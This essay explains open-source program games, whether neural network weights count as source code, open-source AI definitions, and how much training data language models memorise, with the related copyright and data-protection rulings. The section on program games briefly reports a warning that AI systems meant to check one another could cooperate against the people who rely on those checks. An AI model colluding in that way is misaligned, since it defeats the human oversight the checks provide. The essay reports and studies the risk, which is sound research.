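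CliqueBot relies on source code in the narrow sense. It defects if the other program's text has a single extra space, even though the space doesn't change what that program does. If the text it compared also included memories, it would defect against any copy of itself with different memories.

Later programs look for proofs about behaviour instead of comparing texts. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

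When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, it cooperates only if it can prove that it cooperates, which looks circular. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this. If a system of logic can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If it has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Proofs of limited length need a more careful version of the argument, and Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the copies cooperate whenever the limit is high enough.

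Critch and colleagues left open what happens between DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues solved this by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. In the logic they use, the swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length, and it turns the statement DupocBot is trying to prove into the one CupodBot is trying to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it would cooperate, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

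Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They also simulated populations made up of eight programs, in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. When they assumed the opposite answer to that question, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could cooperate against the people who rely on the checks.

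They use "program" for anything that commits a player and that others can inspect, including a neural network's weights, a company's bylaws and a constitution. They also consider players who have only partial information about each other's programs. If both players can always change what they will do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes of the program game are those of the ordinary game, in which both players defect. In their experiments, cooperation generally rose as the programs had more information about each other.

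This result limits what an agent can leave out when it shows another player its code. Suppose its program is "cooperate unless the flag in memory is set". A player who reads the program but not the flag can't tell what the agent will do, and the agent can change its behaviour by setting the flag. To make its cooperation credible, the agent has to show everything that affects its next action, which means its state as well as its program. It doesn't have to show its history, except where the history is the only evidence of its state.

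### Language models that write the programs

People wrote the programs in these theoretical studies, but in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them. They first tested whether models could understand such programs, using 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' descriptive names were hidden, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Much stronger models have appeared since.

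In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program that could read the other's source code, and the programs played ten rounds. Each model then read the other's latest program and the results, and wrote a new program. They did this ten times. The first programs used each other's source code the most, and later ones used it much less. But more than 90% of the later programs showed signs of responding to the opponent's previous one. The models had taken over studying the opponent, while their programs relied increasingly on what had happened in play.

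The player's visible code therefore covered only ten rounds of its behaviour. After that, its actions depended on the model, which the other player couldn't read. Predicting the player over all ten stages would require the model's weights and context as well as the program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models different instructions and calculated which instructions would spread if higher-scoring models became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of models instructed to avoid deception was stable, but so was a population instructed to deceive. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, models instructed only to maximise their own score displaced both. The ability to read the other side's program made cooperation possible in these games but did not guarantee it.

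### Parameters in place of a program

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace the text of a program with a list of numbers, or parameters, that the other player can see. In their simplest version, each player chooses a single number. A fixed formula turns both numbers into probabilities of cooperating:

probability that player 1 cooperates = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' numbers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The coupling, γ, determines how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number, and if γ is 0, neither responds.

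Each player learns by repeatedly adjusting its own number in whichever direction raises its payoff. For example, suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Both players' numbers start near 0, so each initially cooperates about half the time.

- If player 1 becomes more likely to cooperate, it loses 1.5 for each unit of added probability. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and defecting earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3.
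- If player 2 becomes more likely to cooperate, player 1 gains 3.5 per unit. Player 1 earns (3 + 5)/2 = 4 on average when player 2 cooperates and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 when it defects.

Raising θ₁ raises both players' probabilities of cooperating, and its effect on player 2's probability is γ times its effect on player 1's. Player 1 therefore gains by raising θ₁ if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, or γ is more than 3/7 (about 0.43). Selfish learning starts to move towards cooperation above that threshold and towards defection below it. In simulations of four games, the switch happened close to the threshold calculated from the formula.

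The threshold applies only near the starting point. To test whether full cooperation is stable, Todorov and colleagues hold one player's number at its maximum and check whether the other player's payoff keeps rising as that player's number increases to its maximum. If this holds for both players, neither can gain by lowering their number. Full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test when the coupling is strong enough.

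They also replaced the formula with a small neural network that could learn how strongly to respond to the other player. Networks that started with a coupling above the threshold reached cooperation. Networks that started with no response to either player's number did not reliably find it, although they could represent it.

The formula in the simple version works like an interpreter, and the two numbers are the data it reads. The players choose the numbers, but the formula makes each player respond to the other, and neither can opt out. Much of the cooperation therefore comes from the formula, which the players didn't choose. Predicting what either player will do requires the formula and its value of γ as well as the two numbers.

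## Whether trained weights are code, 2017–2026

A trained neural network is like the players in Todorov's games, but much larger. A fixed program combines a list of numbers, called weights, with an input to produce an answer. Training sets the weights, and a network with only one weight can show how.

The network's answer is its weight, w, times its input. It starts with w = 0, and the training data consist of two examples. The right answer for an input of 2 is 6, and the right answer for an input of 1 is 3. After each example, the training program changes the weight by this rule:

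new w = w + 0.1 × (right answer − network's answer) × input

The network answers 0 on the first example, so w becomes 0 + 0.1 × 6 × 2 = 1.2. It answers 1.2 on the second, so w becomes 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 × 1 = 1.38. If the training program keeps going through the examples, w approaches 3. The network then triples any number it receives, without using the examples.

A language model has billions of weights, and it learns by predicting how passages of text continue. For each weight, the training program works out whether raising or lowering it would have made the correct continuation more likely, then moves it slightly in that direction. After training, a short program runs the model. It turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, layer by layer, until it has a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the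 text and repeats the process. The same program could run another model of the same design with different weights, much as Turing's universal machine could read another machine's table.

### Weights as a new kind of software

In 2017 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in his essay *Software 2.0* that neural networks are a new kind of software. In Software 1.0, as he called it, a programmer writes each line. In Software 2.0, people collect examples of the behaviour they want, write a rough skeleton of the program (the network's design) and let a computer search for weights that work. Karpathy wrote that the source code is then usually the dataset and the skeleton, and that training compiles the dataset into the finished network.

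This matches how engineers often work. When a network fails on rare cases, they tend to add more examples of those cases instead of writing new code. Karpathy imagined a version of GitHub, the code-sharing site, where each change would add or correct labels in a dataset. He had also tried writing weights directly and found it "kind of hard".

However, the comparison with a compiler is loose. An ordinary source program determines what the compiled program should do with every input, but a dataset gives answers only for the examples in it. The two examples above fit the rule "triple the input", but they also fit a rule that triples 1 and 2 and turns every other number into 0. The tripling network can't learn the second rule because its design can't express it. The design of a large network rules out much less, and the result also depends on the random starting weights, so two engineers who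 use the same data and design will usually get different weights and some different answers.

The weights and the program that runs them are source code in the wide sense, because together they determine how the network responds to any input. Karpathy's claim about datasets concerns the narrow sense, which depends on what people write and edit. What people write and edit can change quickly. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, summarises a later talk in which Karpathy added Software 3.0. In Software 3.0, people program a language model in English, and the prompt is the source code.

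### Control without programming

Ten years before Karpathy's essay, Bergstra and Middelburg (2007), in *Machine Structure Oriented Control Code Logic*, gave a reason to deny that learned values are a program. They define control code as any code that can control a machine's behaviour, and a program as control code obtained by programming. In one of their examples, a neural network built as hardware learns firing thresholds for its artificial neurons. Those thresholds can then be used to control a machine that has to solve the same problem, but nobody programmed them, so Bergstra and Middelburg don't count them as a program. They also deny that a map is a program when a robot with no other software uses it to find a target.

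They also give a test for which of a machine's inputs controls it. One input overrules another if one of its values forces a certain output whatever the other input is, and another of its values forces a different output. The weights of an image classifier pass this test, because one setting makes it answer "cat" for every image and another makes it answer "dog". No image can force an answer, because these two settings give different answers for every image. The weights therefore control the classifier and the image doesn't, although both are lists of numbers.

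The claim that control code of this kind is not a program is harder to defend. Bergstra and Middelburg formally require that each piece of control code have a matching program, in some accepted programming notation, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Weights seem to meet this condition, because by Kleene's theorem one can build them into an ordinary program that simulates the network. They fail only the informal requirement that somebody obtained the code by programming, which concerns the code's history. In the tripling network, a weight of exactly 3 would therefore be a program if a person typed it in but not if training arrived at it, even though the network would always behave the same way.

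In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018), Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues regard both programs and trained weights as parameters that specify a solution within some framework. In their view, the two differ only in what they can express and how much they assume. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, needs no examples because its designer understood the problem, whereas a large network assumes little about its problem and needs a great deal of data.

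Sünderhauf and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to track a small drone. Engineers already have a good method for this, the Bayes filter, which revises an estimate of the drone's position after each measurement. With enough data, the network should either rediscover the filter or find something better that people would want to understand. The researchers suggest that people could gradually extract structure from learned weights until the parameters were few and specific enough to call a program. They acknowledge that some problems may have no such structure.

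Their view fits the mathematics of specialisation, in which data can move into a program without changing what the program computes. But it doesn't say what a person needs in order to change a network, which open-source licences have to specify.

### What counts as the source of an open model

Free and open-source software projects usually define source code as the form people prefer for making changes. Volunteers at Debian, a project that distributes a free operating system, had trouble applying this test to learned models. In *Re: legal questions regarding machine learning models* (2009), a contributor to one of the project's mailing lists asked what "the source form of the work" means for such models.

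One answer is the weights. An engineer who wants a model to handle medical questions better will normally fine-tune it, which means training the existing weights a little further on new examples. Few people could afford to retrain a large model from scratch, even if they had all the data. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In its forum discussion *Training data access*, a contributor also argues that weights are not like compiled code, because the network's operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. But the operations in compiled code are exactly defined too, and people still ask for source code because it is easier to understand and change.

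One Debian developer argued that no form of a model can be the preferred form for modification if the original developers have a better one that they don't publish. This supports counting training data as source code, because developers can filter or extend their data before they train the next version, which outsiders with only the weights can't do. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* (2024) notes that hardware is now powerful enough to rebuild language models repeatedly, though few users have it.

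Which form is better depends on the change someone wants to make. To teach a model a new task, they can use the weights and a few examples. The surest way to get a model that never learned from certain documents is to remove them and train again, which requires the rest of the data and the training program. An auditor may also want the data, because weights, like the bit predictor's counts, seldom show where a tendency came from.

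The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024) counts weights as open source only if they come with the code that produced them and with "data information". InfoQ (2024) describes this as detail about the data's sources, selection, labelling and processing, and quotes Yann Dietrich's explanation that it should be enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Open Source Initiative also counts all the training data that developers can legally share as part of the preferred form. Developers may withhold data they can't legally share, so a model that learned from confidential patient records could still qualify.

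Few well-known models met this standard at first. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Pythia and OLMo as examples of open-source AI, and Llama, Mixtral, Granite and many other commercial models as non-compliant. Another contributor to *Training data access* guessed that requiring fully open data would exclude about 99% of existing models, but thought letting developers hide their data would be a historic mistake.

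The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GNU General Public License, is stricter. Kooyman, who presented its position at a conference in February 2025, said that the parts of a machine-learning system that aren't software have no equivalent of source code. She still wanted the training data to be free, so that users could retrain a model from scratch as well as fine-tune it. FOSS Force quotes the foundation as saying an application can't be free unless all its training data is free. In 2026, according to Briefly's *FSF urges AI vendors to liberate LLMs*, the foundation urged Anthropic and other developers to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code.

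This position rests on what users need to control their computing, so it doesn't require deciding whether data or weights are source code. One free-software advocate similarly thought it hardly mattered whether weights are data or compiled code, since they certainly help control the system's behaviour. Bergstra and Middelburg's idea of control code suits this argument better than their definition of a program does.

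Debian has considered a strict rule but has not adopted one. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records Mo Zhou's proposal to exclude models from the main part of the archive if they came without their original training data or training program, even under a free licence. In an appendix, Debian acknowledges that such models may still meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Under a rival proposal, training data would not count as source code. In *Re: Draft: Proposal Alternative* (2025), a developer who had drafted another alternative thought the rival proposal handled unpublishable data better than his own. One of his examples was a spam filter, which learns from private messages.

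Zhou's proposal was withdrawn before a vote. Another developer had wanted Debian to be able to rebuild every model in the main archive and get the same weights, and in February 2026 a counter-proposal from the previous year returned to the mailing lists in *Re: GR* (2026). In August, Debian's developers voted on whether contributors could use AI. The winning option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits such tools. The vote didn't settle whether weights need their training data. The Open Source Initiative plans a new version of its definition.

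### Language models that write weights

By late 2026, language models could write some neural network weights, which Karpathy could not easily do by hand in 2017. Takehi and colleagues introduced this idea as "weight-space programming" in a report summarised in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026). They found that GPT-6 Astra could write small game-playing networks from scratch. By changing 0.016% of a small language model's weights, Astra also raised that model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

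In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) tested whether weights are a good medium for such instructions. He used 20 families of unpublished puzzle games, so the models could not have learned the solutions beforehand. A language model received a game's source code with about half the levels removed, and had to produce a player that could solve the missing levels. It wrote a Python program in one condition, set the 57,289 weights of a network Lehmann had designed in another, and designed a network and set its weights in a third. It could revise its work up to three times after seeing how the player did on the levels it had been given. The rules forbade training the network or searching for good weights.

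| What the four strongest models wrote | Attempts at missing levels that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A Python program | 97–100% |
| A network of their own design | 68–90% |
| Weights for Lehmann's network | 33–56% |

The networks the models designed themselves were much like programs. Ninety-three percent of their weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Ordinary programs under similar limits on loops and computing still did better, solving 91% against the networks' 79%.

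Lehmann also tested whether training could improve the written weights, which would have been a good reason to use a network instead of a program. In his fixed network, the first update of a standard training method instead removed most of their success, and so did random changes of the same size. When he trained the best model's network designs from an ordinary random start, they solved only 1% within his computing budget.

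Weights can therefore carry instructions, but a language model that can write a program for a task does better to write the program. The result also gives some support to Bergstra and Middelburg, because the way someone obtained a set of weights can show in its structure. The support is limited because Lehmann's rules favoured tidy numbers and every game's rules fit in a short program. There may be no such program to translate for recognising a face.

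In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model alter networks that had already been through training. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program p that reads a network's weights W and some information I about a new task, then calculates new weights:

W′ = p(W, I)

One of the networks translated commands into sequences of actions. During training it had seen "jump" only on its own, so it failed on new combinations such as "jump twice". The program set the numbers that represented "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the jumping action. These edits changed 257 weights, raised accuracy on the new combinations from 0% to 99.8%, and left the old commands unaffected. Training the network on examples generated from the grammar instead raised accuracy to 99.6% but changed 152,718 weights.

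Ten such programs had made an image classifier better at handling noisy or low-contrast pictures. Li and colleagues reran them on five more classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. On average the programs produced 83 to 110% of their original gains, without further help from the language model. Copying the original weight changes to the other classifiers achieved almost nothing.

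The copies failed because networks can do the same job with different internal arrangements, so a unit that is nearly idle in one may be busy in another. One of the programs measures how noise affects a network, looks for nearly idle units and uses them to correct the noise. A list of changed weights records only which units were suitable in the first network.

This matters for the dispute over the preferred form. An engineer can read and edit p like any other program, and she can run it with the weights and some examples, without the full training set. For changes of this kind, she might well prefer p and the weights to the training data. But p is the source code, in the narrow sense, of the change and not of the network it changes.

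Reading weights is a different skill from editing them. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as text, but no way to run the classifiers, and asked what they had learned. The model recognised classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. When Ahmed rearranged one classifier's outputs, the model still grouped the vehicles together, but it named them by their usual order and got every name wrong. It also mistook classifiers of fast food for CIFAR-10 ones. Ahmed concluded that it combined accurate arithmetic on parts of the network with guesses based on familiar datasets. Most of the tests were single runs, and a model that could run the networks might do better.

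### Whether a trained system is made of its past

The training data might still be part of what the system is, even if nobody can read it from the weights. In *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, Öhman (2025) argues that AI "is the past – only processed". He contrasts this with the philosopher Shannon Vallor's description of AI as a mirror that reflects the past. He compares AI to a dish, which consists of its ingredients rather than reflecting them.

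Öhman starts from the idea that data are physical traces of events, and are therefore what remains of the past. He compares training a model on data to refining oil. Tiny sea creatures become crude oil, then petrol, then the motion of a car, and he sees no moment at which the creatures stop being there. He concludes that a trained model is likewise the past in another form, now able to act in the present. He accepts that the model's answers may misrepresent what happened.

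Different histories can leave the tripling network in the same state. If the training program uses the two examples in the opposite order, w goes from 0 to 0.3 and then to 1.38, the same value as before. Repeated training on a single different example, an input of 3 with the answer 9, would also bring w to 3. This is a difficulty for the view that a trained system is made of its history, because it implies that two networks with identical weights can be made of different things even though they will always behave alike.

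Öhman could correctly reply that two identical pancakes can contain different eggs, but each pancake still contains material from its own eggs. A weight of 3 contains nothing specific to either set of examples. A large model keeps much more of its data than this, and researchers can test whether its weights contain copies of particular texts. The answer may differ from one text to another, so the general claim that data survive refinement can't show whether the weights contain a given text.

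The claim is also too broad to separate learned systems from other software. Öhman says that books and scientific theories are syntheses of the past too, and that AI stands out because it interacts with people. By that standard, a hand-written chess program is also made of the past, since it contains what its programmer had learned. And a trained system's past need not be human. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, so its data recorded no human play, although people had invented Go and designed the program.

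Öhman's account of memory is more convincing. He writes that a trained model's memory lies in its architecture and doesn't involve recalling anything, and he compares the model to a person with permanent amnesia who can still answer questions about the past. This describes a system whose state depends on its history but doesn't keep a record of it. His account supports including the weights in a full description of the system, but not the training data.

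His main worry is that AI gives the past too much power over the present, for example when courts rely on AI. That worry doesn't depend on what a model is made of, because a model trained on old rulings could carry their tendencies into new cases until somebody changed its weights, even if no ruling survives in them.

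## Whether language models store their training data, 2020–2026

Researchers can often find out whether a model's weights store a particular text by giving the model the beginning and checking how it continues. In December 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues identified more than 600 passages of training text that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could reproduce, some containing people's names and contact details. How courts describe this ability now matters a great deal, because if a model contains a copy of a novel, anyone who copies the model may be copying the novel too. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over copyright and generative AI.

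### Reproducing a text without an address

A program can reproduce a line of verse from a table that contains only pairs of words. Suppose it reads "how I wonder what you are" and records which word came after which. The table has five entries: how–I, I–wonder, wonder–what, what–you and you–are. Given "how", the program looks up each next word in turn and prints the whole line. No single place in the table holds the line, because the entries can be in any order and none contains more than two of its words.

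If the program also reads "I hope you win", either "wonder" or "hope" can follow "I", and either "are" or "win" can follow "you". If it chooses each word according to how often it has read each pair, the new line lowers its probability of continuing "how" with the original line to 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. Reading the original line three times instead of once raises the probability to 3/4 × 3/4, or about 56%.

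A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, not from a table of word pairs, and the same weights help to predict many different texts. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build a model usually can't tell which weights hold a given passage. But as with a table of word pairs, a model is more likely to reproduce passages that occur many times in its training data.

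### Measuring memorisation in whole books

Researchers call a training text memorised if training has made the model unusually likely to produce it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took passages of 100 tokens and calculated how likely each model was to continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the other 50. That probability is a product:

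p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, p would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

They also checked that good guessing alone could not reach this threshold. One test used a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had even a one in a thousand trillion chance of being reproduced. Another test used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It could continue a few passages from one such book, but these were famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible.

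To cover a whole book, Cooper and colleagues moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time. They calculated how much of the book lay inside at least one continuation that passed a chosen threshold. The table uses a threshold of 1% and compares two novels that were in the training data of all three models.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
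| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorised little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Model size alone does not explain the exceptions. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek's 67B model. Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from its opening words, with a 99.2% match to the original.

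A low memorisation score does not prove that a book is absent from the model. Tests with 50-token openings found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but tests with 800-token openings found nearly 80%. Exact matching also misses copies that differ by a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) extends the measurement to near-exact copies, and Lemley and Cooper report that many apparent failures to reproduce a text are such copies. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also questions the strict definition of memorisation, and finds that much of the Pythia models' memorisation happens early in training.

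Developers keep the weights of most commercial models private, so outsiders can't measure those models this way, but they can still examine the output. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported recovering large, nearly exact portions of books from commercial systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Those models are now well behind the strongest ones, so the results do not show how much of their training data current systems reproduce.

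### Memorising and generalising

A model may also continue a text correctly because it has learned a general rule. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" It may have memorised the answer or worked it out.

They separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands for general patterns in the data. As with epiplexity, a more probable text takes fewer bits to specify, and what the trained model has memorised is the number of bits it saves:

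bits memorised = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1/2^40 (40 bits) and the trained model gives it 1/2^10 (10 bits), the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. If the sentence is a sum that both models can do, the difference is close to zero.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by using random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They trained small models on larger and larger sets of strings until the total memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

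With ordinary text, the models memorised individual examples until they approached this limit. Given still more text, they memorised less of each example and became better at predicting text outside the training set, possibly because a model without room for every example has to rely on what the examples have in common.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on how researchers train and test the models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar test on another family of small models. Lemley and Cooper warn against applying the higher figure to commercial models, because Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most about 20 million parameters.

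Morris and colleagues also found that when they removed all duplicates and made the training set large enough, their models completed training passages no more often than passages they had not trained on, so the successes came from generalising. This seems to conflict with the evidence from books, but people quote and copy famous books all over the web, so their text is duplicated. General skill also did not enable Llama 3.1 to continue the novel published after its training.

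Comparisons of this kind matter even more for computer code, because much of it is predictable. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained on certain code with a reference model that was not. The reference model also reproduced some of the code closely, perhaps because it was boilerplate or because similar code was in its own training data. Only the difference between the two models' results is evidence that the first model memorised those examples.

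### One novel and fifteen trillion tokens

The capacity estimates count against two common claims, that a model contains all its training data and that it is too small to contain any of it. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text at roughly four characters per token and one byte per character. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model could memorise 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes, about 1/1,900 of the text. Even compressed to one bit per character, the text would take up 7.5 terabytes, nearly 240 times the model's capacity.

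The first *Harry Potter* novel has roughly 440,000 characters, or about 3.5 million bits uncompressed. If it held nothing else, the same model would have room for about 70,000 books of that length, or about 15,000 at 0.78 bits per parameter. The model therefore can't contain all of its training data, but it could easily contain any one book.

The average memorisation rate across a collection is a poor guide to how much of a famous text a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. If the books were equally long and a model had memorised all of one book and nothing from the others, the average would be about 0.0005%.

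Developers often report how much their models copy on average. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web pages, over 99% of the tested continuations matched the original for at most six words in a row. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports little copying on average across 965 documents, but one of the documents it flagged for closer inspection was an Estonian medical text that occurred several times in the training data. These tests suggest that a typical document is safe from copying, but an author would need a test of their own book to find out whether it is.

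### Whether the files are in the computer

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a memorised text is in the model just as a file is in a computer, even if nobody can find it there. They define a text as memorised if someone can use the model to reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of it. They compare detecting memorisation to detecting a black hole, which astronomers can't see directly but can identify by its effects.

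The economist Tyler Cowen had mocked such reasoning by imagining a lawsuit against a toothpick company. One can "find" any newspaper article in a toothpick by choosing the right way to measure it and translate the result into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the article comes from the instructions for reading the toothpick. Similarly, a program that repeats whatever a user types can output any article without having memorised it.

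The sizes of the input and output support their reply. A few opening words take up perhaps 100 bits, while the novel takes up 3.5 million. The program that runs the model is the same for every book, so the rest of this particular novel has to come from the weights.

AI companies have argued in court that models contain only statistical correlations. That can be true even if a model contains a copy of a text. The table of word pairs contains only relations between words, yet it is enough to produce the line exactly. "Statistical correlations" describes the form of the information, not how much of a text someone can recover from it.

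Another objection concerns the work needed to recover a text from a model. According to Lemley and Cooper, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), by Adi Haviv and colleagues, compares this work to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan carries some information about what the person saw, but a separate system has to turn it into a picture. Lemley and Cooper answer that a language model needs no such system, because it generates the text itself. This is a good answer for the *Harry Potter* novel. It is less convincing when the researcher supplies half the book as prompts, although the model still has to produce each 50-token continuation.

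Lemley and Cooper doubt that every memorised text is a copy in the legal sense. If a model contains a passage because it generates it once in 1,000 attempts, it seems also to contain the other 999 outputs, and more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. A word processor could produce any novel too, but nobody thinks it contains them all. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the memorised passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the other outputs has a probability of 1 in 100 million. They tentatively expect American courts to find a copy only where the text is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits, though he had no clients when the article appeared.

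Language models store some of their training texts, in the sense that these can be recovered almost word for word. A memorised text resembles a computer file in that reading it out leaves the weights unchanged, whereas recalling something can change a human memory. Unlike a file, it has no known address, may be inexact, and cannot simply be deleted. The word "storage" is misleading if it suggests that a model keeps all its training data like files on a disk.

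A narrower claim avoids both mistakes: given a certain opening, a particular model produces a particular text with a certain probability, which is far higher than for a similar model trained without that text. Researchers can test this claim without locating anything in the weights.

### Two rulings in November 2025

Within a week of each other, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contained copies of its training data. The cases involved different models, evidence and laws.

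In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court (2025) in London ruled on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty had originally complained about the copying of its pictures during training and about the images that users could generate. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty dropped the first claim because the evidence pointed to training outside the UK, and the second after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. This left the claim that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the UK.

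Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but she rejected Getty's claim that Stability's model was one. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features. Getty's central submission was that copying during the making of the model was enough. She called this "entirely misconceived", according to the law firm Wiggin (2025).

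Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that both sides in the case agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training images, so the court did not have to decide between rival tests of memorisation. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly exact copies of some training images from a version of Stable Diffusion, so the ruling is poor evidence that image models never memorise pictures.

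Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports that on 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for the German music-rights society GEMA that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics, which the court thought were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters, and that it did not matter whether they were stored as probabilities, because European copyright law covers reproduction in any form.

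OpenAI had relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining. The court held that the exception covers copies made to prepare data for analysis but not the lasting copies in a model. It also found that the lyrics in the outputs infringed copyright, and held OpenAI responsible instead of the users who typed the prompts. Lemley and Cooper report that the decision is under appeal.

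The Munich court had evidence about particular lyrics, while the London court had an agreed statement about the weights, which could explain much of their disagreement. But the judges' general descriptions of models also conflict. "Patterns and features" can include a whole song if the patterns are specific enough, as the Munich court recognised.

### Personal data in a model

European data-protection authorities have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's commissioner argued in a discussion paper that large language models store fragments of words and the relations between them, but no personal data. On this view, people's rights to see, correct or erase their data apply to a system's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself.

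The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view that December. In Opinion 28/2024, it said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to assess each model. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of getting such data through queries. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

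The Board's test fits the evidence better than a general claim about how models work, because it concerns what someone can recover from a particular model. But personal facts are harder to test than passages from novels. One correct birthday is weak evidence, because a model guessing at random would be right about once in 365 attempts, whereas it would have practically no chance of guessing 50 tokens of a novel. A tester would need to ask about many people and compare the answers with those of a model trained without their data.

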